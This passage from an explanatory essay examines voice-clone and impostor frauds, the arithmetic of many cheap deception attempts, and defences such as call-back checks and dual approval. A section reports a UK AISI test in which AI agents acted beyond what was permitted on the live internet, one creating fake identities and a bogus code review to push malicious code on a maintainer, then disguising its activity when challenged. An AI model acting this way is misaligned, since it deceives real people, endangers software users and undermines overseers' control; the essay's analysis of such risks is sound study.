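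The claim that AI produced the lawyer's voice comes from two unnamed sources, and the bank declined to comment. Even if the voice was not a clone, the criminals needed to deceive only Molesini, because his staff were following a real order from their own chairman. Similarly, the hoax caller deceived Donna Summers and used her authority over Louise Ogborn.

US prosecutors described a similar method in November 2026, when they unsealed an indictment accusing three men of helping to steal about $129 million. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, accounting staff first received a message in their chief executive's name about a confidential deal. They then spoke to someone using a clone of the chief executive's voice, sometimes on video. This caller referred them to a second impostor, who used a real lawyer's name and told them where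 to send the money. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) reports that one of the accused allegedly kept a script with lines to stop employees discussing the calls with colleagues. No court has tested these allegations, and lawyers for another of the men say he was not involved.

In all three of these corporate frauds, the victim heard from more than one apparent source, whereas the Mount Washington caller could only pretend to provide a second one. A cautious employee may take a second source as confirmation, even though the same people are behind both it and the order.

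People can also comply with a caller who has no right to give them orders, if they trust or defer to the person the caller claims to be. A Swiss entrepreneur sent several million francs to Asia after two weeks of calls in the cloned voice of a business partner, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*. In September 2026, a 69-year-old man handed over 5 million rupees after a caller who seemed to be a revered figure in his community claimed to be stranded and asked for a loan. The Free Press Journal's *Mumbai Cyber Fraud* (2026) describes this as voice cloning, but the police were still examining the recordings, and a good human mimic could have made the call.

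Employees who pay out company money resemble the restaurant managers somewhat more than victims who pay out their own money do, because somebody else bears the loss. But these employees believe they are serving the company, and nobody in front of them is asking them to stop.

### Who checked, and when

Several victims would have avoided their losses if they had checked sooner. The Arup employee contacted headquarters after the fifteenth transfer. The man in India contacted the revered figure directly only after a courier had taken the money.

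Some people did check in time. In 2025, an employee of Truecaller, a Swedish caller-identification company, received a call in the cloned voice of the chief executive, checked it and paid nothing, according to Dagens PS's *AI-klonad röst fick banken att skicka 95 miljoner euro*. In 2024, an employee of LastPass, which makes password software, reported calls, texts and a voicemail from someone posing as the chief executive, according to ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do*.

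According to the American indictment, impostors deceived an employee of a New York investment bank into authorising a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it before the money left. The back-office staff had presumably not spoken to the false chief executive or the false lawyer, so they could judge the payment without having heard the impostors' story.

These cases can't show how often checks work, because a company has good reason to publicise an attack that its staff resisted and to keep quiet about one that succeeded. Fideuram's loss took seven months to reach the press, and Molesini cited only personal reasons when he resigned in March.

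Surveys and complaint figures don't provide a compliance rate either. In a Gartner survey cited by Help Net Security, 41 per cent of corporate security chiefs reported at least one incident in the past year involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call. That figure covers only incidents that companies noticed, and it includes those where nobody complied. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related fraud in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Victims often cannot tell whether a voice was synthetic, so some will have failed to recognise AI and others may have thought a real voice was AI.

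### The British test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a cyber-security challenge when, on 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

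In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Outsiders can propose changes to such software, but the agent needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project. It researched the maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One invented person claimed to have checked the code and found nothing harmful, and another thanked that person for the independent review, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026).

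Like the false lawyers in the bank frauds, the false reviewer was meant to make one deceiver look like several people who agreed. But no criminal had planned this deception. AISI had set the agent a technical problem and had not told it to deceive anyone. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, singles this out as the new and troubling part of the incident. Agents tested by Anthropic and OpenAI had already broken into the systems of real organisations, but Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes no attempt in those cases to deceive a person.

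AISI's test conditions encouraged this behaviour. Its staff had given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the problem within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

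It is also unclear whether the agent knew that it was deceiving real people, according to a passage from AISI's technical report quoted by Willison (2026). An agent that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise would be less alarming. But the maintainer was real either way, so the agent's beliefs matter more for predicting what other agents will do than for judging how people respond to agents.

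The GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one of that model's 35 runs. The other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5 runs, about 21 per cent of that model's 43, which is a high proportion. They can't be counted as nine independent decisions to misbehave, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

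The case is poor evidence about obedience because the invented people had no power over the maintainer, who could say no. He was a sort of intermediary, since the harm would have fallen on the project's users. Like Rank and Jacobson's nurses, he could judge what he was asked to approve without finding out who was asking. Reviewing code is also a normal part of a maintainer's work, whereas a restaurant manager has no routine for reviewing orders from the police.

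The agent approached other people directly with messages and files. A member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it in a purpose-built secure environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and the outcome depended on human vigilance. The agent's few known failures offer little reassurance, because an agent with many chances needs to find only one less vigilant person.

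### The arithmetic of cheap attempts

If 1 per cent of people would comply with a call and their responses are independent, the chance that 300 people all refuse is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A caller who tries 300 people therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At the $0.39 per call that the researchers in Lisbon paid for their automated system, the 300 calls would cost about $117.

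A plan that needs particular people is much harder. If three named people must all comply and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the plan succeeds once in a thousand attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Each is ten times as likely to comply as one of the 300 strangers, but the caller cannot replace anyone who refuses.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Situation | Chance of success |
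|---|---|
| 300 independent calls at 1%, with one success enough | 95% |
| The same, but a warning after 50 calls cuts compliance to 0.1% | 53% |
| Three particular people must all comply, at 10% each | 0.1% |
| Three roles to fill, with ten candidates for each, at 10% each | 28% |
| One manager at 10%, then two subordinates at 90% each | 8% |

The hoax caller in Mount Washington needed somebody to guard Ogborn, but not Jason Bradley in particular, so the caller's position was closer to the fourth row than the third. Fideuram resembles the last row, because once the chairman believed the story, the staff who made the transfers were probably very likely to comply. Carrying out a plan that involves several people may therefore be only slightly harder than deceiving the person they all answer to.

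The outcomes of the calls stop being independent when people warn each other. Someone who recognises the call may tell colleagues, the police or a newspaper, and everyone who hears the warning becomes harder to fool. Making more calls also makes an alarm more likely. If each of 300 people has a 1 per cent chance of raising an effective alarm, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will. The alarm still has to reach the people the caller has not yet called, and for years warnings about the hoax calls often did not.

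Responses can also share a cause. If a company never pays on telephoned instructions, 300 of its employees might all refuse for that reason. In the extreme case, a story has a 1 per cent chance of fooling everybody and otherwise fools nobody. The average compliance rate is still 1 per cent, but 300 calls are no more likely to fool someone than one call is.

An AI may also change its approach between attempts. When somebody publicly challenged the AISI agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. If the share of targets who complied rose from 1 to 2 per cent after the first 100 calls, a caller could expect five successes in 300 calls instead of three. Human callers learn too, as the members of Pranknet did by listening to each other. An AI system could learn faster if its copies shared what worked, and the agents that reused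 another's accounts had already done something similar. But changing the story does not help if the target rings the real chief executive to check.

The American indictment allows a rough check on the 1 per cent figure. The three men and their associates allegedly targeted thousands of companies, according to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026). The six successful thefts that prosecutors identified averaged about $5.3 million. At that average, stealing $129 million would take about 24 thefts, which is a success rate of 1.2 per cent if the group targeted 2,000 companies and lower if it targeted more. If prosecutors picked out the largest thefts and the true average was $1 million, there would have been 129 thefts, or about 6 per cent of 2,000 companies.

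These are rates per company approached, and many employees may have ignored the first message and never heard a cloned voice, so compliance among those who took the call could have been far higher. But the estimate suggests that a fraud can be extremely profitable even if it fails with more than nine in ten of its targets.

### Defences against a false voice

Official advice still includes listening for faults in a synthetic voice, but the FBI concedes that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. Its better advice is to call back to verify the caller's identity. It also recommends that families agree on a secret word, which could expose a cloned version of a relative's voice but would not have helped a restaurant manager, who shared no secret word with an unknown policeman.

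A call-back check has to use contact details that did not come from the caller. In the scheme described by the American prosecutors, the false lawyers used the names of real ones. An employee who looked up the name might have found that lawyer listed at a real firm and been reassured. To expose the fraud, the employee would have had to contact the lawyer through the firm's own number, or contact the real chief executive.

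Swedish banks also advise companies to require two people to approve a payment, according to Dagens PS. If each approver has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling for a fraud, both will fall for it 1 per cent of the time. But if the second approver signs whatever the first has accepted, the chance stays at 10 per cent. The rule therefore probably works best when the second person has no contact with the caller and is free to question a superior. The New York bank's back office is one case where such a safeguard worked, but there is no measured failure rate.

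Another kind of defence tells people which requests are never genuine. The Criminal Division of the US Justice Department has announced that its staff will not contact the public by text or encrypted messaging app to ask for money or threaten to freeze bank accounts. Anyone who knows this can reject such a message without working out who sent it, but the defence fails if people don't know the rule. The McDonald's manual contained a similar rule about strip searches, and there was a dispute over whether the Mount Washington staff had ever seen it.

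The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. A labelling rule is unlikely to deter a criminal who is willing to impersonate a chief executive, but it could make deception harder if it led companies to build models that refuse to pose as human. The commercial models that Gressel and colleagues tested did not refuse to pose as human.

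Nobody in the AISI case had asked an agent to use a false identity, so preventing that kind of deception depends on how developers train their agents and how operators restrict and monitor them. AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed that instruction. It has since decided to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run, so that staff can block such actions before they reach anyone.
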